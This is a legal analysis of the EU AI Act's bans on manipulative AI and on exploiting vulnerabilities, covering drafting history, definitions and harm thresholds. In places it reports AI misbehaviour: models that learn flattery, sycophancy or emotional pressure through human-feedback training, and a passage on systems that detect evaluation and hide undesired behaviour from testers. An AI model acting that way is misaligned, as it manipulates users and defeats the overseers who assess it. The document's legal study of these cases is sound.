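# The EU AI Act's Ban on Manipulative AI and the Exploitation of Vulnerabilities

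## What the ban says and how its wording was reached

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 lists the practices that the Act forbids, and the first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), or point (a), bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b), or point (b), bans AI systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover only practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. They have applied since 2 February 2025.

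The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Practices in the top tier are illegal. High-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, may be sold if they meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. Systems in the third tier must meet disclosure requirements, and the rest are subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. The tiers can overlap, so a high-risk system that meets all its requirements is still illegal if someone uses it in a way that Article 5 forbids.

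The ban applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal purposes. A company outside the EU falls under the Act if it offers its system in the EU or if people there use the output. Article 5 also covers systems released under an open-source licence. Research and testing before a system reaches the market are exempt, so a laboratory may study manipulative techniques even if it could not lawfully sell a system that used them.

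### The recitals and the Guidelines

Like other EU laws, the Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties. Recital 29 explains the manipulation ban. Unlike Article 5, it states that harm may build up over time, that the harm need not be intended, and that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves violations.

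The Act also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidance on the bans. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) ("the Guidelines") came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. In *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss nonetheless expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive, which seems right because there is little other guidance.

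Formally, the Commission approved only the content of a draft that February. Formal adoption was to follow translation into every official EU language, according to heise online's *AI Act in practice*. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, dates the full set of language versions to 29 July 2025, so that is the most likely date of adoption. The Commission has promised regular reviews, but there is no sign of a revised edition so far. However, a 2026 amendment added two bans to Article 5 itself, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

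### The conditions of each point

The final wording of point (a), given in RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, has five conditions, all of which must be met for a violation.

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group.
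4. The distortion comes about by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is easy to meet. Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether paid or free, and online access is enough. The European Commission reads "use" to cover any point in a system's life and any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

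Point (b) does not require any particular technique, so a system could breach it by entirely open means. It covers a system that exploits "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or a specific group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted in a blog article from Oxford University Press (2024). The objective or effect must again be a material distortion of behaviour, and the harm must again be significant. But point (b) does not mention informed decisions, and it counts harm to the person or to another person, not to a group.

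### Fines and enforcement

Violations of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to EUR 35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. EU institutions can be fined up to EUR 1.5 million. Paul, Weiss note that the rules on penalties took effect only on 2 August 2025, so the ban applied without them for its first six months.

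National market surveillance authorities, which police the Act's rules on AI systems, are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU institutions. An authority can act on its own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other countries, and the Commission can ultimately decide whether the practice is prohibited. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI body, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

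The European Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the heaviest penalties. Only the penalties support that conclusion, since grave interference with people's freedom is, if anything, a reason to read a ban broadly. The Court of Justice might not adopt the Commission's view.

### The 2021 draft and its critics

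The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Under EU procedure, the Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected Parliament then each adopted a position, and the two negotiated a common text.

The Commission's draft of the ban was much narrower than the law now in force. Point (a) covered only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. Point (b) required the same purpose and covered only groups vulnerable through age or through physical or mental disability. Under both points, the harm had to be physical or psychological, so a system that caused only financial loss was outside the ban.

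Commission officials illustrated the draft with two examples. In one, a company plays an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins to keep them driving longer than is safe, using AI to find the most effective frequency. In the other, a doll with a voice assistant coaxes a child into increasingly dangerous challenges presented as a game. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought these examples bordered on the fantastical and concluded in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the bans might have little practical impact.

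Their argument starts with four necessary conditions for manipulation, drawn from Marijn Sax's doctoral thesis on health apps. The manipulator must act intentionally, act covertly, use another person's decision-making to further the manipulator's own ends, and do so by exploiting a vulnerability, in a broad sense. The draft roughly matched the conditions on intention, covertness and vulnerability, but it replaced the condition about the manipulator's ends with harm to the victim. Covertly steering someone to your own advantage is ordinarily understood as manipulation whether or not it harms them, but the draft left it legal if it caused no harm.

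Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to making harm the trigger. Harm often accumulates without any single event serious enough to prove, and they pointed to domestic abuse law, which has moved from counting individual assaults towards recognising patterns of control. The draft also ignored harm to groups. Its recital 16 ruled out a presumption of intent where the distortion came from factors outside the provider's control, which they took to exclude harm caused by how a system's users behave, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. It was also unclear which company would be liable if one company's system classified people by emotion and another used the classification to hurt them.

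They objected to the intent requirement on practical grounds. Few sellers would admit that they meant to distort behaviour, and a seller could offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. Sellers of spyware already market their products as child trackers.

They also thought the draft ban added little to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law that forbids traders to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The draft also covered decisions unrelated to buying, but its harm requirement cancelled most of that gain. They suggested looking at alternatives such as Canada's privacy statute, whose test is whether a reasonable person would consider a company's purposes appropriate.

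### Who changed what

Parliament's amendments of June 2023 contain nearly every phrase that separates the final law from the 2021 draft, but the Council had introduced some of these changes first. In the autumn of 2021 it circulated a compromise text. Malgieri and Tiani reported at the time, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (2021), that this text removed the need to prove an intention to manipulate and added vulnerabilities based on social and economic condition. Both changes are in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text that went to ministers for their meeting of 6 December 2022.

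The European Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows them beside the Commission's draft. The table compares all four versions.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
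| Link to distortion | "In order to" | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision, point (a) | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Vulnerabilities, point (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, personality traits | As Council |
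| Whose vulnerabilities, point (b) | A specific group's | A specific group's | A person's or a specific group's | As Parliament |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Harm to groups, point (a) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |
| Exception for medical treatment | None | In a recital | In point (a), for subliminal techniques used with consent | In a recital |

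The Council added the words "objective or effect" and included social or economic situation as a ground of vulnerability. Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, the largest single extension of the ban, as well as harm to groups and the protection of individuals under point (b).

The Council of the European Union's version of the ban excluded financial harm. Its article covered only physical or psychological harm, and its recital left financial loss to consumer law. Parliament replaced "physical or psychological" with "significant" in both points, which made it possible to cover financial loss, but its version of recital 16 still described the harms as physical or psychological. Only recital 29 of the final, negotiated text expressly names financial interests.

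Parliament proposed extending point (b) to "known or predicted personality traits", which would have covered a system that infers that someone is impulsive and exploits that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objected that the amendments mentioned personality traits six times and never defined them. The negotiators dropped the phrase from point (b), but it is unclear whether the missing definition was the reason. The European Parliament's summary of the final text lists only age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting someone's temperament therefore does not by itself breach point (b), though it may still breach point (a).

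Recital 29 also combines text from the Council and Parliament. It is based on the Council's recital 16, which supplied the opening warning about AI that nudges people into decisions in ways that impair their autonomy. The mention of advertising as a lawful practice comes from Parliament's version. According to its own record, Parliament approved the finished law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

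### How far the final text met the objections

The complaint about intent was the most successful. A provider can now break the law through its system's effect, whatever the provider intended, although the word "purposefully" before "manipulative" still makes intent matter to a small extent. The complaint about collective harm succeeded only in point (a).

Other objections were answered in texts with less legal force. Recital 29 accepts that harm can accumulate. It also limits the passage about outside factors to those that a provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee and mitigate, so a company that can see its users' behaviour making a system harmful cannot easily use that behaviour as an excuse. Another objection was that a provider could sell a general-purpose system and leave the manipulation to the customer. The European Commission maintains that providers must not market any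 system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and must build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. This is a sensible reading of a ban on "placing on the market", but it does not bind the courts.

The final text moved closer to the consumer law directive that critics said it duplicated. Parliament's phrase about impairing the ability to make an informed decision closely follows the directive's definition of material distortion, but is not limited to commercial transactions. According to the recital, the two laws are complementary. They overlap more than they did in 2021 because the ban now covers financial harm.

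In their central objection to the Commission's 2021 proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked legislators to reconsider whether a ban on manipulation should depend on harm at all. The legislators kept the harm requirement. They admitted more types of harm but required the harm to be "significant", a word absent from the proposal. A manipulative system that causes real but minor psychological harm would have met the proposal's harm condition but does not meet the law's.

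## Which techniques count as subliminal, manipulative or deceptive

A system falls under point (a) only if it deploys at least one subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act does not define these terms, so the working definitions come from the European Commission's Guidelines.

A subliminal technique influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions and opinions. For example, an AI system might flash an image during a video too quickly for viewers to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. One of the Commission's examples is a system that plays background audio to make users more anxious. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, with the aim or the effect of deceiving people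 and changing their behaviour. For example, a chatbot might imitate a relative's voice to scam someone.

These categories overlap, since much manipulation works without people noticing it. The overlap matters because "purposefully" qualifies "manipulative" but not "subliminal", so a covert technique that counts as subliminal does not have to be purposeful. Grammatically, "purposefully" could also qualify "deceptive", but the Commission does not read it that way, since it accepts that a technique can be deceptive in effect even if it was not meant to deceive.

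### Two meanings of "subliminal"

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) compares a narrow definition with a broad one. On the narrow definition, which is close to how psychologists use the word, a technique is subliminal if it uses a stimulus that is strong enough to affect people's behaviour but too weak or too brief for them to notice. On the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effects on their decisions, values and beliefs, even if they notice the stimulus.

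A flashed image is subliminal under both definitions. Misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another, meets only the broad one, because people see what influences them but don't notice its effect. A covertly tailored message also meets only the broad definition. In an experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, Facebook users saw different versions of a make-up advert depending on their predicted personality. Extroverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Users could see that they were looking at an advert, but not that someone had chosen its wording to suit their personality. Adverts that matched the user's personality led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, although other researchers have questioned the method.

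The narrow definition has a scientific problem because unnoticed stimuli do not seem to do very much. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, such stimuli tend to lose their effect within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that people already intend. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2005 analysis of many studies that found a minimal and statistically insignificant influence on behaviour. In one experiment, however, drivers used less energy when their seats and seatbelts gave them feedback through faint vibrations, even if they reported noticing nothing. But those drivers may well have wanted to save energy anyway.

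People still worry about subliminal manipulation, although the evidence that it works is weak. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticises a recent article on AI negotiation agents for relying on a 1996 experiment on unconscious priming, in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites the same experiment when it considers whether a text chatbot could use subliminal techniques. It concludes that this would be hard to prove, since users consciously read what the chatbot writes. If the sceptics are right, the techniques that meet the narrow definition seldom change behaviour. Almost no system would then breach point (a) by subliminal means, because the ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour.

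Bermúdez and colleagues based their defence of the broad definition partly on the legal text. When they wrote, the draft of point (a) covered only subliminal techniques. The Council's version of the recital mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive and then "other subliminal techniques", which suggested that a technique could be subliminal without a hidden stimulus. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* also preferred the broad definition, as better suited to the Act's aims. In the final recital 29, however, the phrase became "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", which removes the best textual argument for the broad definition. There is also much less need for that definition, since the ban now has two further categories for influence that people can see.

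*Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) treats the whole passage in recital 29 as a definition of subliminal techniques, and classifies deepfakes, personality-based political targeting and networks of bots as subliminal. This definition is too broad. One of the paper's examples is the network of TikTok bots that inflated a candidate's views and likes during Romania's 2024 presidential campaign. Voters saw those numbers and drew a false conclusion about the candidate's popularity, so the technique was deceptive rather than subliminal.

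The European Commission's Guidelines adopt the broad definition almost word for word, but their examples are narrower. Five of the seven kinds of subliminal technique they list involve stimuli that people do not notice. The other two are misdirection and altering users' sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent. The Guidelines give highly persuasive messages built from someone's personal data as an example of purposeful manipulation rather than of a subliminal technique.

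One objection to the broad definition is that it covers too much, since few people know how a search engine ranks its results or how a shop picks its recommendations. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, give three replies. First, the question arises only for systems that bear on people's decisions, which leaves out uses such as industrial automation and video compression. Second, a technique is a method that predictably produces a result, so a feature that happens to leave a few users unaware doesn't count as one. Third, subliminal techniques are lawful unless they distort behaviour in a harmful way. But Bermúdez and colleagues accept that a message could count as subliminal if a company refined it through repeated A/B tests, comparing versions to find the most influential. A lot of online marketing works like that. The broad definition therefore excludes rather little, and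 what the ban covers depends mostly on its other conditions.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

If a court preferred the narrow definition, a tailored message containing nothing false would breach point (a) only if it was "purposefully manipulative", which could depend on whose purpose counts.

Some critics think the word "purposefully" requires proof of human intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes having to prove intent by a chatbot's creators or users as an exceptionally high bar. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, take the word to imply "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". They fear that the ban will miss models that flatter users or shift their rhetoric to please them, since this behaviour emerges from how models generate text in conversation, without anyone planning it.

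Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that the words "deploys" and "purposefully" attribute strategy and a guilty mind to a statistical process. They worry that authorities will try to establish what a system "intended" instead of asking what outputs it produced and who configured it. They propose replacing the wording with "output-effect analysis".

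According to the European Commission's Guidelines, a system can break the ban even if no human meant it to manipulate anyone. It may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many instances of them, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings. If flattery or emotional pressure earns higher ratings, the training strengthens it. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

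The grammar of Article 5 supports the Commission's interpretation. The AI system "deploys" the techniques, so "purposefully" most naturally describes what the system does. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for implicit objectives, which nobody has to have programmed. Lasser-Chere and colleagues regard this wording as a mistake. But if they have read it correctly, it still supports the Commission, because it does not require the purpose to be a human's.

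The phrase "objective, or the effect" gives the Commission less support than it seems to, because it concerns the distortion of behaviour, whereas "purposefully" concerns the technique. Suppose a company deliberately uses guilt to keep people on its app and distorts an important decision without meaning to. The words "or the effect" would cover this case even if "purposefully" required a human purpose. They do, however, rule out the view of Li and colleagues that the ban covers manipulation only where it is intentional and subliminal. Under Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, nobody need intend the harm, but the recital also discusses when there is an "intention to distort behaviour", which suggests that the drafters thought intention had some relevance.

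The exception for incidental manipulation is harder to find in the law. Whether a technique is purposeful cannot depend on whether the provider took precautions against harm, because an accidental effect is still accidental when the provider was careless. The Commission seems to have read a standard of reasonable care into a sentence that does not mention one.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* offers better ways to separate incidental from purposeful manipulation. It considers whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system acts with intent, and how unaware people are of what it is doing. It defines intent by behaviour, which requires no claim about minds. A system intends an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and gains from it. A consistent pattern of manipulation that earns the model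 higher ratings could count as intentional, whereas a single manipulative reply produced by chance would not. An authority would need good access to the model to show what it predicts.

Precautions make more sense as evidence of the provider's intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* borrows the idea of indirect intent from Jeremy Bentham, who imagined a hunter shooting at a deer while knowing that the shot is likely to hit King William II. The hunter does not aim at the king but accepts the likely result. A provider is in a similar position if its own tests show that its chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving and it releases the chatbot unchanged, but not if it tried to fix the problem.

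On balance, the Commission's reading is more plausible, but a court might hesitate to adopt it because "purposefully" doesn't naturally describe behaviour that nobody chose. The reading is also broad, although the Commission itself argues that the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

### Hallucination, impersonation and accurate deception

A definition of deception that includes effects could cover hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, because invented facts can deceive people and change what they do. The European Commission writes that a system which hallucinates incidentally may not count as deceptive, given the state of the art. This is most likely if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

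Li and colleagues question this exemption, arguing that hallucination is too built into how these models generate text to be called "incidental". They also argue that notices like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protect providers from liability but do little for users. They are probably right about the notices. But the word "techniques" offers a better reason for the exemption, if it means methods that predictably produce a result, as Bermúdez and colleagues suggest. A model that invents a court case at random is not using a method to influence anyone, even if its rate of errors is predictable.

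Li and colleagues classify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a type of hallucination, but it pushes consistently towards agreement. They note that training on human feedback may encourage it. A provider that knew this would struggle to argue that its system's sycophancy was incidental.

Impersonation is the easiest technique to classify as deceptive, because a system that poses as a friend or relative gives false information about who is speaking. The Act separately requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI and deepfakes to be labelled. The European Commission accepts that this reduces the risk of deception, but says a labelled deepfake or chatbot could still breach point (a) if it distorts people's behaviour despite the label and meets the other conditions.

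The Guidelines also treat as deceptive a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had already described this in nearly the same words. This behaviour is hard to fit into point (a), because the system deceives its testers, who are usually not the people it later harms. The ban could apply if the false test results led the testers to approve a system they would otherwise have held back, and the system then seriously harmed someone else. Oddly, the provider would then be liable for releasing a system that had deceived its own staff, and its defence would presumably depend on how well it had tested the system.

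Li and colleagues also object that the ban overlooks accurate but misleading output. They are only partly right, because the European Commission's definition covers misleading as well as false information. In discussing the distortion of behaviour, the Commission also cites a 2013 consumer case in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. A chatbot that truthfully states a loan's low monthly payment but buries the total cost could therefore be deceptive. The objection is stronger for output that is neither true nor false, such as flattery or a one-sided selection of opinions. The ban probably covers such output only as manipulation, so the dispute about "purposefully" applies here too.

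### The line between manipulation and lawful persuasion

In its Guidelines, the European Commission uses four criteria to identify lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Lawful persuasion is transparent, so people get accurate information and an explanation of the system's objectives and functioning. They know about the attempt to influence them and freely accept it. Persuasion benefits both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. It also complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. The Guidelines contain no rule for cases where these criteria conflict.

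In the Commission's example, a system infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This is clearly manipulation, because the consumers pay more and neither know about the practice nor have agreed to it. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is using persuasion.

It is less clear what happens if the shop discloses only part of what it does. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes secrecy about the intent to influence from secrecy about the means. The shop might reveal its intent by announcing that it analyses emotions to increase sales, but keep its means secret by not mentioning that its prices rise when a customer feels low. This announcement is probably not enough, since the Commission expects an explanation of how the system works, but there is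 no guidance on how detailed the explanation must be.

Advertising is even harder to classify. Following recital 29, the European Commission accepts AI-personalised adverts if they do not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to subvert people's autonomy. This is circular, since it means that advertising is not manipulative as long as it does not manipulate. The criteria of transparency and mutual benefit do not help much, because adverts exist to serve the seller and viewers rarely know how a company has tailored the adverts they see. Taken literally, these criteria would make the personality-matched make-up adverts manipulative.

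Compliance with other laws probably matters most for advertisers. Data protection law requires free and informed consent for some personalised advertising, for example when a social network uses data about what people do elsewhere online. An advertiser that has obtained this consent can argue that people knew about the tailoring and accepted it. But consent doesn't guarantee that the advertising is lawful under the Act, because the Commission writes only that practices which comply with such laws are more likely to be lawful.

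The language course uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, and the Commission does not consider it manipulative if it is transparent and learners freely agree to it. This result is sensible, but it does not clearly follow from Article 5, which bans subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones and contains no exception for consent. Recital 29 mentions consent only in connection with medical treatment. Under the narrow definition, the cues remain subliminal because learners still do not notice them. Under the broad definition, they are arguably not subliminal, since learners know that the course is influencing them, how it works and what it is meant to achieve. The course could also fall outside the ban because it is unlikely to impair an informed decision or cause significant harm.

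Consent also has to be real. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues illustrate this with the difference between strenuous exercise and forced labour, but note that informed consent is hard to obtain for AI systems that ordinary users cannot understand. A learner can easily understand what a hidden vocabulary cue does, but someone using a system that adapts to them over months will find it much harder to know what they are agreeing to.

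Recital 29 also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work even on someone who recognises it. The European Commission allows persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as to reason, while Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list appeals to fear among the ways influence can bypass reason. An app that openly plays on its users' fears could therefore count as either persuasion or manipulation.

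A company should not hide stimuli, impersonate people or secretly read emotions to raise prices, but it can safely give accurate recommendations that users understand and control. For the many cases between these extremes, Bermúdez and colleagues offer a procedure for designers, though they do not claim that it ensures legal compliance. The designer first asks whether the system predictably influences people's decisions and, if so, whether users are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, its method or its effects. If they are, the designer checks whether this significantly reduces their ability to act on their own values, and then assesses the risk of harm. The designer should also keep monitoring the system, because its effects may change with use.

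This is useful advice, but each step requires judgement, and two careful companies could reach different answers about the same tailored advert. The definitions of the techniques are too vague for a company to rely on them alone when fines can reach 7% of turnover. It would do better to make sure that its system is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, because even plainly manipulative techniques fall outside the ban when such harm is not reasonably likely.

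## How much distortion and harm the ban requires, and whom it protects

Point (a) bans a system that uses a manipulative technique only if the system changes people's behaviour enough and harms them enough. The Act describes both thresholds in general words like "materially", "appreciably" and "significant", and gives no figures.

### When influence becomes material distortion

The European Commission interprets a material distortion as a substantial effect on behaviour. Under point (a), the technique must also substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. To make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each and, where relevant, how the AI system may be affecting them.

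Suppose a hotel's chatbot falsely tells a customer that only one room is left. The lie changed her decision if she would otherwise have compared prices and gone elsewhere, but not if she had already decided to book. An authority can't rerun the conversation to find out. But if the company tests its messages on random groups of users, its records may show roughly how many decisions the message changed, based on the difference in bookings between the groups.

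The distortion can be either the objective or the effect. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, and it need not match the purpose stated in the instructions. As an example of distortion by effect, the Commission describes a well-being chatbot built to promote healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into extreme exercise without rest or water, it can breach point (a) even though nobody intended this.

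The Commission adds that the effect need not have happened yet, as long as the system is capable of producing it. This comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a practice only has to be likely to change a consumer's decision. The wording of Article 5 supports this reading less well, because "reasonably likely" qualifies the harm and not the distortion. A court could require proof that at least one person's decision actually changed when nobody aimed to distort behaviour. But the Commission's reading makes more sense for a ban that applies from the day a system goes on sale, when it may not have any users.

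The directive also supplies the standard of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Authorities apply this standard using their judgement and do not have to show that a certain percentage of people would be misled. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. For the AI Act, the Commission asks how a technique would affect the average individual in the group the system targets.

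This standard works badly when a system tailors a message to one person. A shopping assistant might learn that a man buys rashly after arguing with his brother, and time its offers accordingly. The average customer would ignore those offers. The more precisely a system targets someone's weakness, the less likely it is to fail a test based on the average person, when it should be more likely to fail. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that the average-consumer standard may help little with highly personalised messages.

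The Commission therefore lets authorities consider the specific individual when assessing the average person proves difficult or ineffective. Article 5 supports this, since it refers to the behaviour of "a person". A provider can't know every user's weaknesses in advance, which seems a fair objection for a system that treats everyone alike, but not for one that has inferred a user's weakness and acted on it.

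### What counts as significant harm

The harm may be physical (including damage to property), psychological, financial or economic. In most cases, the Commission does not count bruises or temporary discomfort as significant harm, but it does count injuries that seriously affect someone's health. Psychological harm is harder to measure, and the Commission gives no comparable threshold for it or for financial loss.

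The Commission lists five considerations for authorities deciding whether harm is significant: its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. A loss that most adults could absorb may be significant for a child or a disabled person. The Commission derives these considerations by analogy from other EU law, citing two Court of Justice rulings on protected natural habitats. The analogy is loose because those rulings concern damage to a site, whereas Article 5 concerns harm to people who make decisions.

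These considerations can also conflict. Suppose a deceptive system tricks a million people into paying EUR 5 each, or EUR 5 million in total. The Commission says the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. For most people, losing EUR 5 is neither. The system therefore probably falls outside the ban, which is odd given that AI makes it easy to manipulate very many people slightly.

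The same uncertainty affects indirect harm. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly, yet it tells authorities to consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as direct ones. For point (b), whose text mentions only harm to the person or another person, it relies on recital 29 to include wider effects. Its examples include higher healthcare costs and lower productivity after AI systems have exploited children. These instructions are compatible if significant harm to some individual is always necessary and wider effects only add to its weight, but they are hard to reconcile if wider effects alone could meet the threshold.

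The Commission's examples of harmless manipulation are more helpful. A company may send its staff fake phishing emails to train them. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, even if they feel some stress, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Article 5 does not provide for weighing harm against benefits, but the conclusion is still right because temporary discomfort is not significant harm.

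The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly very subjective. It contrasts the significant harm the ban requires with the broader "significant effect" in the automated-decision rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Political targeting based on voter profiles, for example, could significantly affect voters without significantly harming them. The vagueness probably favours companies, because an authority that wants to impose a fine has to defend its view of each threshold in court.

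### Causation and precautions

The ban requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The Commission does not list causation among its formal conditions, but the Future of Privacy Forum sensibly treats it as one. The link is missing if someone becomes depressed because of life events that the provider could not foresee.

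To decide whether harm is reasonably likely, the Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and whether they took appropriate measures to prevent it. It recommends telling users clearly what a system can and cannot do, giving them control over it, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards. The ban applies in the well-being chatbot example because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider did not take such measures.

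Article 5 does not mention precautions, but they can affect whether the ban applies. If a filter reliably blocks dangerous advice, significant harm is no longer reasonably likely, so one of the ban's conditions is not met. The case is harder when reasonable precautions fail. Suppose a provider tests its chatbot to the highest industry standard, and the chatbot still manipulates a user into seriously hurting himself. Article 5 covers systems that actually cause significant harm and makes no exception for careful providers, but on the Commission's approach this provider would have a good defence.

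For unintended manipulation, then, the Commission has more or less turned the ban into a duty of care, under which a company is liable if it behaved unreasonably. *Manipulation and the AI Act* similarly argues that the law treats intention as reasonable foreseeability. The ban remains stricter for a company that manipulates deliberately, since it can hardly claim that it tried to prevent manipulation it had designed.

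Article 5 does not describe a duty of care, though such a duty is a reasonable way to regulate systems whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict. Authorities would follow the text more closely by finding a violation and taking the company's care into account when setting the fine. The Act already requires them to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent and what the company did to limit the harm.

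### Harm that builds up over months

*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's despair over weeks, months or years, in conversations that each seem insignificant. The paper acknowledges that the Act counts accumulated harm, but argues that such harm probably couldn't be proved. Its main example is a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. He was already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

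The Commission answers part of this objection. It lists cumulative effects among its considerations, accepts that psychological harm may not be apparent at first, and says that the timing of the harm does not matter where a system encourages addiction-like behaviour. It also asks only for a plausible causal link, so the chatbot need not be the sole cause. *Manipulation and the AI Act* offers a useful comparison, the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. A coroner concluded that depression and harmful online content had both played a part in her death by self-harm. Algorithms had recommended much of that content to her. A coroner's finding does not establish liability, but it suggests that an official body can trace harm to an accumulation of content. Such deaths are now public knowledge, so providers will struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable.

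Point (a) requires people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but someone whose mood sinks over several months may never take an identifiable decision. The Commission partly addresses this by widening the condition to cover behaving in a certain way, which might include opening the app again every evening. Point (b) does not mention decisions, so it suits gradual harm better, but it protects only certain groups.

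### The three protected grounds

Under point (b), age covers children under 18 and older people. For example, a game could breach point (b) if it analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to make them play compulsively. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment which, together with other barriers, hinders someone's participation in society.

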